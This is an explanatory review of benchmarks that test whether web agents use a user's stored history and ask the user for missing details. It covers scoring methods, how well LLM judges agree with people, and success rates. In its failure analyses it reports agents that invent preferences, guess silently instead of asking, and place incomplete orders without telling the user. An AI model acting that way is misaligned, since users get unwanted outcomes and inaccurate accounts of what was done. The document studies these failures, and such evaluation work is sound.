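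Location is the benchmark's best test of whether an agent notices what it needs to know about the user, because the request may give no sign that location matters. An agent that handles both preferences perfectly but overlooks the location scores 10 out of 15, or 0.67. But Kim and colleagues report location only as part of the preference score, so their results don't show how often agents noticed that they needed it.

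### Does the judge agree with people?

Kim and colleagues checked their scoring on 50 new queries. A GPT-4.1 agent attempted each query twice, once with each access scheme. Human annotators, who knew the correct values, compared the two runs on the website, the preferences and the task itself, and either picked the better run or called it a tie. The researchers then compared these decisions with the judge's scores.

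They repeated the comparison with judges that saw less of the run. One saw the agent's actions but not its reasoning or look-ups, and another saw only the final action and the reasoning for it. The table shows each judge's correlation with the annotators, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relationship.

| What the judge sees | Website | Preferences | Task completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full run with reasoning | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
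| Actions only | 0.77 | 0.40 | 0.64 |
| Outcome only | 0.80 | 0.23 | 0.59 |

Seeing the agent's reasoning mattered most for judging preferences. Any judge can see that an agent went to Amazon, but the final page often doesn't show whether the agent chose a hardcover because of the user's history. Simple agreement with the annotators on preferences was 88% for the judge that saw the full run, 56% for the judge that saw actions, and 46% for the judge that saw the outcome.

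These figures are rough because there were only 50 queries. By the standard formula, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation of 0.72 runs from about 0.55 to 0.83. Some of the full judge's advantage may also come from its fuller rubric rather than from seeing the look-ups, because the judges without them could score only whether the agent applied each preference.

Three annotators labelled the same pairs of runs and were fairly consistent, agreeing on every website comparison, 92% of the preference comparisons and 81% of the task-completion comparisons. But they chose the better run in each pair and did not judge whether each look-up came at the right step. The correlation of 0.72 therefore supports using the preference score to measure personalisation, but not timing.

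Kim and colleagues also tested whether the scores depend on the choice of judge. They had GPT-5-mini and two openly available models score the same runs, and measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Agreement on preferences was 0.79 with pre-execution access and 0.74 with on-demand access. Agreement on task completion was 0.68 with pre-execution access and 0.62 with on-demand access. The 0.62 is below 0.667, the conventional minimum for drawing tentative conclusions.

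The judges also agreed less about the website when the agent had on-demand access. This may be because the agent spreads its look-ups through the run, making them harder to follow. If so, the scores are least reliable in the condition that Kim and colleagues designed to test situational awareness.

### Scoring questions to the user

When an agent can question the user, a test must also measure whether it asks for the right things. In the restaurant task in *iPrefBench*, one set of criteria checks whether the agent made a booking, and another checks whether it chose the right restaurant, time and party size. An agent can meet all of these criteria by guessing correctly or by asking the user about every detail, so Ning and colleagues score its questions separately.

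An LLM judge first splits the agent's messages into questions. It counts "What time, and for how many people?" as two questions because the user has to supply two values, but "Would you like 7:00, 7:30 or 8:00?" as one because it concerns a single decision. It counts repeated questions each time. The judge then matches each question to one of the task's ask-only details, or marks it as matching none.

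For each task $t$, let $U_t$ be the set of ask-only details, $Q_t$ the list of questions including repeats, and $E_t$ the set of ask-only details that the agent asked about at least once. Then:

$$\text{Ask recall} = \frac{\sum_t |E_t|}{\sum_t |U_t|} \qquad\qquad \text{Ask precision} = \frac{\sum_t |E_t|}{\sum_t |Q_t|}$$

Ask recall is the share of ask-only details that the agent obtained by asking. Ask precision is the share of the agent's questions that obtained a new ask-only detail.

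The restaurant task has two ask-only details, the time and the party size. Suppose the agent asks three questions:

1. "What time would you like to eat?" This obtains an ask-only detail.
2. "Which restaurant do you usually go to?" The agent could have found this in the history.
3. "What time did you say?" This repeats the first question.

The agent obtained one of the two ask-only details, so its ask recall is 50%. Only one of its three questions obtained a new detail, so its ask precision is 33%. If it had asked only for the time, its recall would still be 50% but its precision would be 100%. Both measures are needed because an agent can achieve perfect precision by asking one necessary question and guessing everything else.

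Ning and colleagues add up the counts across all tasks before dividing. If the same agent also asks two questions in a task where the history contains every missing detail, its recall stays at 50%, but its precision falls to 1/5, or 20%. The 54 tasks with no ask-only details are therefore useful, because any question in them lowers the agent's precision.

Precision penalises all unnecessary questions equally. An agent that asks "Your usual table at Harborline Seafood?" before paying a large deposit loses as much precision as one that asks something irrelevant. Some users might welcome the question about the table, even though the history already contains the answer.

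Trinh and colleagues use similar measures but count repeated questions differently. Their precision is the share of questions that concern any missing piece of information, even if the agent has already asked about it. By that definition, two of the three restaurant questions are relevant, and precision rises from 33% to 67%. They then combine precision and recall into a single score, Ask-F1:

$$\text{Ask-F1} = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2 \times 0.67 \times 0.5}{0.67 + 0.5} \approx 0.57$$

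Ask-F1 is low if either precision or recall is low. In an example from Trinh and colleagues, an agent asks 50 questions to resolve four of five gaps. Its recall is 80%, but its precision is 8%, so its Ask-F1 is 14.5%. Using a single score makes it harder for an agent to do well by asking about everything, but it can make it unclear whether an agent asks too much or too little.

None of these measures records when the agent asked. The judge in *iPrefBench* receives the agent's questions and the ask-only details, but not the steps at which the agent asked. An agent that asks for the party size after confirming the booking gets the same ask recall as one that asks beforehand. The agent that asks late would probably fail the separate check on the party size. However, an agent that interrupts the user five times during a task gets the same scores as one that asks the same five questions together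 at the start.

Ning and colleagues also use the terms "on-demand" and "pre-execution", but for two conditions that differ in when the agent asks the user questions. The agent normally has the user's whole activity log from the start, so it never has to decide when to look something up.

### How reliable are the question counts?

Ning and colleagues use Claude Sonnet 5 as the judge. To check it, two people labelled 100 runs, 50 each. The table shows how often the judge agreed with them and gives Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and is 1 when agreement is perfect.

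| What the judge decides | Agreement with people | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the agent met each criterion | 95.7% | 0.89 |
| Whether the whole task succeeded | 97.0% | 0.94 |
| Which ask-only details the agent asked about (recall) | 95.2% | 0.90 |
| How many unnecessary questions it asked (precision) | 93.9% | 0.82 |

Agreement was lowest for precision, which is also the hardest to check. A person and a model may split the same message into different questions, so Ning and colleagues compared only the number of unnecessary questions in each run. The person and the model could agree on that number but disagree about which questions were unnecessary. High agreement is also easier to reach when agents rarely ask anything, and no agent in the main test averaged more than 0.35 messages to the user per task.

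Each person labelled different runs, so we can't tell from the study how often two people would agree. Knowing this would be useful for precision, since people may disagree about whether a question was necessary.

Claude Sonnet 5, the first judge, also simulated the user and was one of the seven models tested, so it might have scored its own runs too generously. Ning and colleagues rescored all the runs with Gemini 3.7 Flash. The two judges agreed on 96.4% of task successes, 99.1% of decisions about ask-only details and 98.6% of counts of unnecessary questions. Gemini 3.7 Flash was also one of the models tested, but any bias towards its own runs would have shown up as disagreement with the first judge.

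The scores also depend on the simulated user, which should answer each question truthfully and volunteer nothing else. People checked 89 exchanges and found three faulty answers. In one, the agent asked about the date, party size and restaurant for a booking, and the simulated user also gave the time. The agent could then book the right time without asking for it. This kind of error raises the booking score but not ask recall, which counts only what the agent asked about.

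### Scoring the step itself

A test that measures timing directly needs a standard for when the agent should have acted. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (Huq, Wang and colleagues, 2026) takes this standard from real users and scores a model on how closely it predicts the step at which a user intervened. *FLUID* (2026), a study of assistants that guide people through tasks, instead uses a window that starts at the first sign of need and ends when help is no longer useful.

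For the restaurant booking, a range of acceptable steps for each question would work better than a single correct step. The agent could ask about the party size at any point from the user's request until it confirms the booking. If the usual restaurant was full, the agent could ask about an alternative only once it had seen that no tables were left.

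## How well do web agents fill gaps from a user's history?

So far, web agents have made poor use of a stored history. Kim and colleagues took the first measurement by testing five language models from 2024 and 2025, each on 150 Level 2 requests, which mask both the website and the user's preferences. No agent completed any request correctly without the history, and the best agents completed 13% with it. The table shows the success rates when agents could search the history at any step (on-demand) or only before their first action on the web (pre-execution).

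| Model | AgentOccam, on-demand | AgentOccam, pre-execution | Browser-Use, on-demand | Browser-Use, pre-execution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 7% | 7% | 13% | 10% |
| GPT-4.1 | 6% | 7% | 13% | 13% |
| Qwen3-80B | 7% | 5% | 3% | 3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2% | 0% | 2% | 3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1% | 0% | 1% | 2% |

A rate of 13% is about 20 of 150 requests, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9% to 19%, so small differences in the table could be due to chance. The agent program also seems to affect the results. Browser-Use gives the model a fuller description of each page, while AgentOccam keeps only a few key elements. Kim and colleagues suspect that this pruning removes context the agent needs to apply a preference. However, Qwen3-80B completed more requests with AgentOccam than with Browser-Use.

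### How much of the failure is navigation?

Most of these agents also failed when nothing was missing from the request. The three best models (o3, GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-80B) averaged 23.8% success when the request stated everything (Level 0), 16.3% when it hid the website (Level 1) and 7.8% at Level 2.

About 76 of every 100 requests failed even when fully specified. Hiding the details made another 16 fail, which is two-thirds of the requests that the agents could otherwise complete. Most of the failures came from navigation, but the missing details account for most of the drop in success when a request is vague.

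GPT-4.1 with Browser-Use and on-demand access scored 0.467 out of 1 for task completion. Every completed task scores 1, so the agent completed at most 46.7% of the tasks. Perfect knowledge of the user could not have raised its success rate above that figure unless it also helped the agent use the website.

Agents also mishandled preferences they already had. Even at Level 0, where they only had to follow the instructions, they scored 0.92 for preferences and 0.97 for the website. Kim and colleagues found that agents often applied some constraints and dropped others. In one search for an external drive, they set the right capacity and port but ignored the $120 budget.

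Agents succeeded more often when a written profile of the user's preferences replaced the history, which suggests that part of the difficulty is working those preferences out. With Browser-Use, GPT-4.1's success rate rose from 13% to 25% with on-demand access and to 27% with pre-execution access, so it still failed about three-quarters of the requests. o3's rate rose from 13% to 15% and from 10% to 17%, respectively. Some of the gain may come from preferences that the profile states but the generated history never made clear.

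### Four kinds of mistake

Kim and colleagues sort the personalisation failures into four types. The first, redundant history access, usually starts with a search that is too broad. The agent comparing cruise excursions first searched for the user's "usual shore excursion preferences" and found nothing useful. It then searched by activity type, activity level and price range, and learned that the user tended to spend $30 to $70 per person. After that, it repeated the search in almost the same words and retrieved an entry about family activities in Nashville.

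The agent then selected the price filters "$50–$99.99" and "$100 or more", which did more harm than the extra searches. They excluded the cheaper half of the user's range and included trips well above it.

In the second type, personalisation hallucination, the agent invents a preference, such as the four-star minimum in the monitor search. The agent silently guessed this minimum, reasoning that the user "likely wants well-reviewed products". Kim and colleagues often saw agents assume that everyone wants higher ratings or lower prices.

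In a history retrieval failure, the search misses relevant entries. For example, one agent could not identify the Baltimore Orioles as the user's baseball team, so it reported only the American football results and told the user it had found no preferred baseball team. Unlike the user who was given the invented monitor rating, this user could see what was missing and supply it.

In the fourth type, history utilisation failure, the agent finds the right information but doesn't apply it. One user wanted to check seats for concerts in their preferred genre. The agent learned that the user lived in or near Los Angeles and liked lower-level seats close to the stage. It then searched the ticket site SeatGeek for Kendrick Lamar and SZA without setting the city, and reported that neither had a concert in Los Angeles. It had also failed to identify the user's preferred genre, and chose those two artists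 because the user had once searched for their venues. A single run can therefore contain several of the four errors, and setting the city alone would not have answered the request.

### Is success impossible without the history?

The 0% in *Persona2Web* for agents without a history can't settle this, because those agents can't earn the rubric's points for retrieving history entries. The rubric also counts a request for clarification as a failure, because the test has no user to reply.

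According to the summary for general readers on Kim and colleagues' conference page, agents should infer what users want "rather than asking them to repeat known preferences". That is a reasonable goal when the agent has the user's history, but an agent without it knows no preferences, so it is sensible to ask. Without the history, Browser-Use asked and AgentOccam guessed, and both scored 0%.

Tests with different scoring give a better idea of how often guesses succeed. *ADAPTARENA* (Shin, Lù and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from September, checks only the agent's final answer or the state of the page. One kind of task asks how long a journey will take without specifying the means of transport, so an agent that assumes the user drives will be right for some users. With no information about the user, six newer models succeeded on 7% to 9% of the 480 tasks.

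*PersonaTrail* also credits an agent for applying the right preference, however the agent arrived at it. Without a history, agents succeeded on between 0% and 2% of requests that depended on a habit, so they clearly needed information about the user.

### Is GPT-4.1 better at noticing what it needs?

Kim and colleagues base their case for GPT-4.1's situational awareness on small differences between on-demand and pre-execution access. With AgentOccam, its average personalisation score was 0.658 for on-demand access and 0.639 for pre-execution access. With Browser-Use, the scores were 0.767 and 0.727.

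The researchers later ran GPT-4.1 three more times with Browser-Use. Its preference score was 0.790 under both schemes, and only its website score remained slightly higher with on-demand access (0.834 against 0.807). Between December 2025 and March 2026, its preference score with pre-execution access rose by 0.104, far more than the difference between the schemes. These results are not evidence of a special ability to notice needs as they arise.

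The reverse finding for Qwen3-80B is firmer. In the repeated runs, it scored 0.560 for preferences with on-demand access and 0.774 with pre-execution access. Gathering information first helped, though this may be because the model is poor at combining look-ups with navigation rather than because it plans well.

In the reruns, GPT-4.1's reported success rate fell from 13% to about 2%, even though all of its separate scores rose. A misplaced decimal point is a likely explanation. The reported rate with on-demand access is 2.2% with no variation between runs, which is impossible with 150 requests because three successes would be 2.0% and four would be 2.7%. A rate of 22% would be exactly 33 successes. The lower figure could still be correct if the reruns used fewer requests.

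### Does a better-organised memory help?

The agents in these experiments searched individual history entries. *PersonaTrail* tests whether organising the history beforehand helps. Its 2,524 requests cover 317 websites and 200 fictional users. To create the histories, an AI agent carried out tasks on live websites while keeping each user's preference fixed. For example, it might look up five to eight books in one genre, selecting the genre each time. The histories record every click, so evidence of a preference is mixed with a lot of irrelevant activity.

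Picking the most common entry in a user's history identified the right preference for only 6.9% of the single-website requests, because people mostly click search buttons, menus and cookie banners. The model Qwen3.6-27B identified the right preference 61.9% of the time when it read the entire history, before it had to do anything on a website.

The proposed memory system, PACMEM, turns these records into two kinds of notes:

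1. A language model divides the history where the user's activity changes, and the system joins neighbouring pieces that serve the same goal. Each resulting episode becomes a factual note with a title, times, web addresses and actions.
2. The system groups similar episodes, and a language model describes the habit that each group shows, such as a favourite website or genre.
3. For a new request, the system finds up to six candidates of each kind. A language model scores their relevance from 0 to 10 and discards those below 5. The agent receives at most three factual notes and four notes about habits.

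The table compares this memory with other ways of giving Qwen3.6-27B the user's history, for requests that depend on a habit and requests that refer to a single past event.

| What the agent receives | Habit, one website | Habit, several websites | Past event, one website | Past event, several websites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No history | 2.0% | 0.2% | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| Raw entries found by similarity in meaning | 46.4% | 10.3% | 20.8% | 7.4% |
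| A profile written from the whole history | 42.1% | 20.2% | 16.6% | 1.8% |
| PACMEM's notes | 53.6% | 25.4% | 64.8% | 39.0% |
| The relevant raw sessions, chosen in advance | 84.5% | 27.1% | 61.3% | 15.9% |

Organised memory helped most with past events. A general profile leaves out dates and web addresses, and with raw records the agent has to reconstruct what happened from clicks. The agent did better with PACMEM than when it was given the correct raw sessions, so the form of the information mattered as well as whether the agent could find it.

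For habits on one website, giving the agent the correct raw sessions instead of PACMEM's notes raised success from 53.6% to 84.5%. The notes may have omitted useful evidence, or the sessions may have shown the agent which pages and filters to use. For habits involving several websites, success was only 27.1% even with the correct sessions, which suggests that navigation was the main obstacle.

An AI judge also attributed between 62% and 96% of PACMEM's failures to navigation, depending on the model and the type of request. The weaker models often repeated the same actions until they reached the 30-step limit.

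AWM and ReasoningBank, the two main alternatives in the comparison, store reusable methods for completing tasks, which help an agent learn how a website works but not what its user prefers. For a user who repeatedly read articles about one advertising product, they recorded how to filter a blog by category but not which category the user chose. Longer histories made the problem harder for every system. AWM's success on past events at a single website fell from 34% to 4% as the number of recorded sessions grew.

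*PersonaTrail* also reports newer models on *Persona2Web*, using its original scoring:

| Model | No history | Look-ups before execution | PACMEM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 10.8% | 16.2% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0% | 7.1% | 13.3% |

With the original look-up method, neither newer model beat GPT-4.1's 13%. PACMEM added about six percentage points for each, but that is at most about nine more successes on a test of 150 requests. Both models are smaller and cheaper than the strongest ones available in late 2026, so the results don't show what the best current agents could do.

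### Where does the information get lost?

Shin and colleagues separate the stages more clearly by giving agents progressively more help. They created ten fictional users with twelve preferences each, and recorded one session per preference on copies of a shop, a forum and a map service. Half the test tasks depend on one preference and half on two.

The paper's method, AdaptiveAgent, adapts to the user during use, without retraining. It retrieves two past sessions that seem relevant to the new task. A small model, GPT-5-nano, then summarises the user's preference from the screenshots of those sessions, and the main agent receives this summary with the instruction. The results below are for Gemini 3 Pro, the best of the six main models.

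| What the agent receives | Success rate |
|---|---|
| No information about the user | 7.71% |
| AdaptiveAgent's summary | 15.62% |
| A profile that GPT-5 reconstructed from all the sessions | 17.71% |
| The user's full profile | 68.33% |
| Only the preference information the task requires | 82.92% |

Adapting to the user doubled Gemini 3 Pro's success rate, but from a very low base. The gain came from information about the right person, since the rate fell to 7.50% when the researchers swapped in the history of a user with contrasting preferences. Qwen3.5-27B gained less, rising from 8.96% without history to 11.04% with AdaptiveAgent.

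The largest loss, almost 53 percentage points, occurs between the full profile and the history. Choosing the relevant preference from a complete profile accounts for about another 15 points. When that choice was made for it, Gemini 3 Pro failed only 17% of the tasks, so navigation was a much smaller problem than in *Persona2Web*, which used older models on live websites and required full marks on several scores.

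Agents had more trouble applying a user's past sessions than finding them. AdaptiveAgent retrieved a relevant session for 72% of the tasks, but Gemini 3 Pro's actions matched the user's preference in only 28%. The worst case was a preference for how to filter products, where the search found the right session 75% of the time but the agent's behaviour matched the preference only 3.3% of the time. A common mistake was to infer that the user liked to sort products by price or name rather than filter them.

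Two people who viewed 60 of the recordings without labels identified the preference correctly 86% of the time on average, so the information was usually visible. GPT-5-nano wrote the summaries for all six main models, so the low success rates partly reflect how well it interprets screenshots. A stronger model might recover more of the information.

Gemini 3 Pro completed only 47% of the tasks in which its actions matched the right preference. Shin and colleagues conclude that operating the website is a separate bottleneck, and they document agents that clicked unsuccessfully, got stuck in loops or failed to stop. But the same model completed 83% of all tasks when it received the correct preference directly. Although the two percentages cover different sets of tasks, the contrast suggests that some apparent navigation failures began with a vague or incomplete summary.

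Tasks with two preferences were even harder, with Gemini 3 Pro's success rate falling from 22.9% on single-preference tasks to 8.3%. The researchers treat this as evidence that agents struggle to combine preferences, but the drop is no steeper than one would expect from having to get two things right. If an agent had an independent 22.9% chance of satisfying each preference, it would satisfy both only about 5% of the time.

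### What do real shopping histories add?

The histories in these three benchmarks come from fictional users whose preferences the researchers chose in advance. *APeB* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, July 2026) instead uses 5,648 shopping sessions by real people on a platform that combines videos, livestreams and a shop. In each session, the shopper searched at least twice, viewed many items and bought something within 30 minutes. The average history contains 187 interactions from the 60 days before the session.

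The model receives a search query, records from the shopper's history and an average of about 14 products that the shopper viewed. It has to rank the purchased product first. It doesn't operate a website, so navigation can't cause a failure. The researchers compare an early, vague query, such as "campus ootd" (outfit of the day), with the shopper's last specific query, such as "oversized long-sleeve". The table shows how often GPT-5.2 and UniSAR, a specialised model trained on shopping records, ranked the purchased product first.

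| Query and history | GPT-5.2 | UniSAR |
|---|---|---|
| Vague query, no history | 23.8% | 14.1% |
| Vague query, with history | 25.6% | 25.9% |
| Specific query, no history | 33.4% | 18.3% |
| Specific query, with history | 37.4% | 29.2% |

A random choice would be right about 7% of the time. For the vague query, adding the user's history improved GPT-5.2's result by less than two percentage points but UniSAR's by nearly twelve. The history therefore contains useful evidence, though some of UniSAR's gain may come from learning facts about the products that GPT-5.2 can already infer from the descriptions.

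The choice of alternative products has an even larger effect. When the alternatives were random items from the dataset, GPT-5.2 identified the purchase from the vague query 95.9% of the time. It could rule out most of these items without knowing anything about the shopper. A test of personalisation needs alternatives the user might plausibly have chosen. Otherwise, it mostly measures whether the model understands the request.

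Yang and colleagues also tried to make the history easier to use. Replacing raw records with a list of extracted preferences made no difference for GPT-5.2 and improved two other models only modestly. In another method, GPT-4.1 used past activity in the same product category to rewrite the vague query before a second model ranked the products. This raised the success rate of GPT-5.2 in its reasoning mode from 24.2% to 26.9%. With the shopper's own specific query, the rate was 37.0%, so the rewriting closed only about a fifth of the gap.

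Some of that difference may be impossible to recover from the history. Shoppers often decide what they want while browsing, so their final query can contain details they had not chosen at the start. The previous 60 days of history can show which clothes someone usually buys, but not that they have just decided on an oversized shirt.

The purchased product is also an imperfect measure of what the shopper wanted. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that stock and the order in which the platform displayed the products influenced what people bought. Some of the rejected products might have pleased the shopper just as much, so a model that ranks one of them first has not necessarily misjudged the shopper's preferences.

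## Do agents ask the person when the history cannot answer?

Agents rarely ask, even when only the user has the answer. Ning and colleagues tested seven models from 2026 on the 130 phone tasks in *iPrefBench*. Each agent had the user's whole activity log and could question a simulated user. It was instructed to check the log first, and to ask instead of guessing if an important detail was still uncertain. Tasks had an average of 0.89 details that only the user could supply, but the agents sent the user only 0.08 to 0.35 messages per task.

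The table shows how they did, including their ask recall and ask precision.

| Model | Tasks completed | Actions completed | Inferable details right | Ask-only details right | Ask recall | Ask precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 47.7% | 91.6% | 76.3% | 51.3% | 44.2% | 65.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39.2% | 83.1% | 74.2% | 41.5% | 25.7% | 60.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.2% | 78.6% | 69.2% | 40.1% | 23.9% | 77.1% |
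| Kimi K3 | 36.2% | 85.8% | 73.0% | 39.3% | 15.9% | 75.0% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 31.5% | 77.6% | 67.8% | 33.2% | 25.7% | 60.4% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 30.0% | 79.6% | 67.5% | 21.1% | 10.6% | 70.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 26.2% | 77.5% | 62.1% | 29.4% | 21.2% | 70.6% |

The best model, Claude Opus 5, completed 91.6% of the required actions but only 47.7% of the tasks, partly because a task counts only if the agent gets everything right. The average task requires about two actions, so an agent that completes each one 91.6% of the time would complete all of them in roughly 83% of tasks. Most of the remaining drop comes from wrong details, such as booking a restaurant table for the wrong number of people.

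Failing to ask explains only some of the wrong details. Fifty-four of the tasks have no details that an agent can learn only by asking, so an agent that never asked but did everything else perfectly would complete at least 41.5% of the benchmark. Only Opus 5 exceeded 41.5%. Each of the seven models also got between 24% and 38% of the inferable details wrong, even though it had the evidence it needed.

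Opus 5 asked the most, and many of its questions were unnecessary. Judging from its scores, its 46 messages contained about 75 separate requests. About 50 of these obtained a detail that only the user knew, while the other 25 or so repeated an earlier request or asked for something irrelevant or already in the log. Even so, it asked about fewer than half of the details that only the user knew.

When agents asked questions, they usually worded them well. An LLM judge checked whether each message made clear what the agent wanted to know, whether the user could answer it, and whether it listed the options when there were only a few. Every model averaged at least 94%. The most common fault was asking the user to choose something, such as a colour, without listing the options in stock, which the agent could see on the screen. These scores cover only the questions that agents decided to ask, which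 may have been the easiest to phrase.

### Did the agent notice the choice, and where was the answer?

Ning and colleagues examined every failed run by Claude Sonnet 5 (79 tasks) and Qwen3.8-27B (96 tasks). At least 84% of each model's failures included a mistake about what the user wanted. They sorted these mistakes by whether the agent noticed it had a choice to make, and whether the answer was in the history or known only to the user.

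| | The answer is in the history | Only the user knows the answer |
|---|---|---|
| **The agent doesn't notice the choice** | Missed inference | Silent default |
| **The agent notices the choice** | Wrong inference | Silent guess |

The two errors in the middle column are failures to use the history. One agent missed an inference by ignoring the user's habit of choosing bar seats, and the other made a wrong inference by recording a run for a user who had switched to cycling.

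The agent silently defaulted to the app's pre-filled dates when it booked a round trip for "a few days coming up". Its reasoning never considered that the user might care about the dates. Most people would ask about the dates before anything else, so it should have been easy to decide that a question was worth the interruption.

In a silent guess, the agent considers asking the user but guesses instead. Qwen3.8-27B's written reasoning often included "should I ask?" before the model reasoned its way to a guess or read too much into the user's past behaviour. In the restaurant task, for example, an agent might notice that the party size is missing, see that the user's recent bookings were for two, and book for two, even though the user might be bringing friends to tomorrow's dinner.

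The people labelling a run distinguish the two errors by what the agent writes down. The instructions asked for a concise summary of the reasoning at each step, so an agent might consider the travel dates, accept the app's values and not mention it. The labellers would then mistake a guess for a default.

Qwen3.8-27B failed more tasks than Sonnet 5, but both models made the four types of error in similar proportions. Ning and colleagues attribute this to developers optimising agents to work autonomously. The explanation is plausible because an agent gains nothing by asking when it learns from fully specified tasks. However, they did not test it by comparing models with different training.

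### More history reduces needless questions, and some necessary ones

Ning and colleagues tested whether a longer history helps agents. They gave the agents none of the user's log, selections of the events most relevant to the request, or all 3,051 events. With the 50 most relevant events, Qwen3.8-27B's score for inferable details rose from 35% to 63%. The full log brought no further gain.

As the history grew, the agents asked fewer questions and their ask precision improved, because they stopped asking about things they could find in the log. But their accuracy on ask-only details barely changed, and they didn't get better at asking for them. Qwen3.8-27B's ask recall fell from 33.6% to 21.2%, as it stopped asking some necessary questions along with the needless ones.

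The silent guesses suggest that having a history can make it harder for an agent to notice what it doesn't know. An agent with a year of restaurant bookings can always find a typical party size and may mistake it for the answer, whereas an agent with no history has no basis for choosing one, so it can more easily see that the information is missing. A better memory system, such as the one in *PersonaTrail*, would help an agent find the usual restaurant but could make this mistake more likely.

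### Agents ask when something blocks them

In the 13 *iPrefBench* tasks where the user's preferred option is unavailable, agents asked 2.3 times as many questions as average, and every model got more of the details that can only be learned by asking right. Ning and colleagues conclude that agents respond more readily to an explicit obstacle than to missing information they have to notice themselves.

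The mix of tasks may explain some of the increase. Usually only the user can name an acceptable substitute, whereas 54 of the benchmark's 130 tasks need no question. If all 13 tasks in this group needed one, an agent that asked only when necessary would ask about 1.7 times as often here as on the whole benchmark. The remaining difference is in the direction the researchers describe, but 13 tasks are too few to measure it precisely.

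Agents did not always ask the user a question, even when they met an obvious obstacle. One user wanted another ribeye steak like the one in their last Costco order, but the steak was no longer listed. The agent tried ten different searches, browsed the meat and seafood section twice, went back to the old order, and reached the 50-step limit with an empty basket. It never asked the user, who would have accepted a New York strip steak from another shop.

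In another task, the user wanted their weekly Trader Joe's groceries, which always included mandarin orange chicken. The agent found none, considered looking for other chicken products, and then moved on to the gnocchi. It placed the order without the chicken or a substitute, though the user would have accepted grilled chicken strips.

Tao and colleagues found a similar pattern in DiscoBench, where some search steps are ambiguous and others contain factual errors. Agents were often better at detecting the errors than the ambiguities, and this difference was clearest among mid-ranking models such as DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7.

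One question refers to a country known as the "Land of Hajimi", an invented nickname that replaced "Land of Windmills" (the Netherlands). A search finds no such country, so the agent can tell that something is wrong. Another question asks about a game that "won an award" and was made by the studio Pathea Games. Two games fit, *My Time at Portia* and *My Time at Sandrock*, and the user means the second. An agent that picks the first can look up its publisher without finding a contradiction.

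A pre-filled booking form is like the second case, because nothing on it tells the agent that it has made a mistake.

### What happens when there is no history to consult?

Other benchmarks give agents a person to ask but no record of the user's history. Agents do no better in these tests, which suggests that trusting the history too much is not the only reason they ask too little.

Deng and colleagues tested 17 models from 2024 and 2025 on *INTERACTCOMP*, their set of questions whose obscure answers resemble famous ones. The best, GPT-5, answered 13.7% correctly when it could search the web and question a simulated user. It scored 9.5% with search alone and 67.9% when it received the hidden details. The option to ask therefore added about four percentage points, out of a possible gain of 58. Its instructions had included a warning that its first understanding of the question was "likely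 incomplete".

Tao and colleagues published DiscoBench in June 2026 and tested eleven newer models on it. All of them came out within six months of the test, according to The Decoder's *AI search agents don't fail at searching*. The best, Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro, reached 43.1%. When the researchers gave five of the models unambiguous versions of the questions, accuracy rose by 27 to 40 percentage points.

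These higher scores don't show that models learned to ask between 2025 and 2026. The questions are different, and DiscoBench's simulated user answers a good question with a descriptive clue instead of a yes or no.

Two further tests cover practical work. Trinh and colleagues use their coding and database tasks with hidden gaps. *AppWorld-UL* (Chen, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026) uses 516 everyday tasks in nine simulated apps, including versions of Amazon and Spotify. In these tasks, an agent might have to ask which of several shirts to return, report that the larger size is out of stock, or get approval for a price increase. The table compares each model's success when it had to decide whether to ask with its success when it had the missing information.

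| Test | Model | Could ask | Had the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deng and colleagues, web search | GPT-5 | 13.7% | 67.9% |
| Tao and colleagues, long web searches | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.8% | 81.0% |
| Trinh and colleagues, databases | Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.3% | 90.7% |
| Chen and colleagues, everyday apps | GPT-5.5 | 41.8% | 78.1% |

In all four tests, the model could do most of the work once it knew what the user wanted. This matches the high rate of completed actions in *iPrefBench* but not the results in *Persona2Web*, where most requests failed even when they specified everything.

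The size of each gap depends partly on how many questions a task requires, so a model that asks for most of the missing information can still fail most tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the missing information in the database tasks. If it had the same chance of asking about each piece, it would ask about all four pieces in a typical task only 14% of the time. Trinh and colleagues allow three attempts, which would raise the figure to 36%, close to the model's actual 39%.

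Other models asked much less. GPT-5.3-Codex asked about 14% of the missing information in the database tasks and completed 5% of the tasks, compared with 86% when nothing was missing. A model's behavior can also vary with the type of work. On software tasks, Opus 4.6 asked about only 35% of the missing information, and its precision fell from 54% to 26%.

### Does forcing agents to ask solve the problem?

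Deng and colleagues first gave agents more chances to ask by raising the limit from 5 rounds to 20 on a sample of 50 tasks. Each round allows one search, one question or an answer. GPT-5 went from 1.1 questions per task to 1.9, and its accuracy rose from 14% to 20%. Claude Sonnet 4 still asked less than one question per task, which suggests that the limit on rounds was not what had stopped the agents from asking.

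They then required the agents to ask a minimum number of questions before answering. With a minimum of eight, GPT-5's accuracy doubled from 20% to 40%. Sonnet 4 improved modestly, while GPT-4o-mini got worse.

Deng and colleagues conclude that models fail through overconfidence rather than lack of ability. GPT-5's result supports this, since it could use the answers once it had them. But its 40% score is well below the 68% it scored when given the hidden details. One reason may be that a yes-or-no answer reveals little. In the hornussen task, an agent that asks whether the players hit a ball learns that they don't, but it still has to guess that they hit a puck.

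GPT-4o-mini's results show more clearly that asking often isn't enough to get the right answer. In the main test, it used 74% of its rounds for questions, the highest share of any model, but its accuracy was 7.1%. GLM-4.5 did equally well using 0.25% of its rounds for questions.

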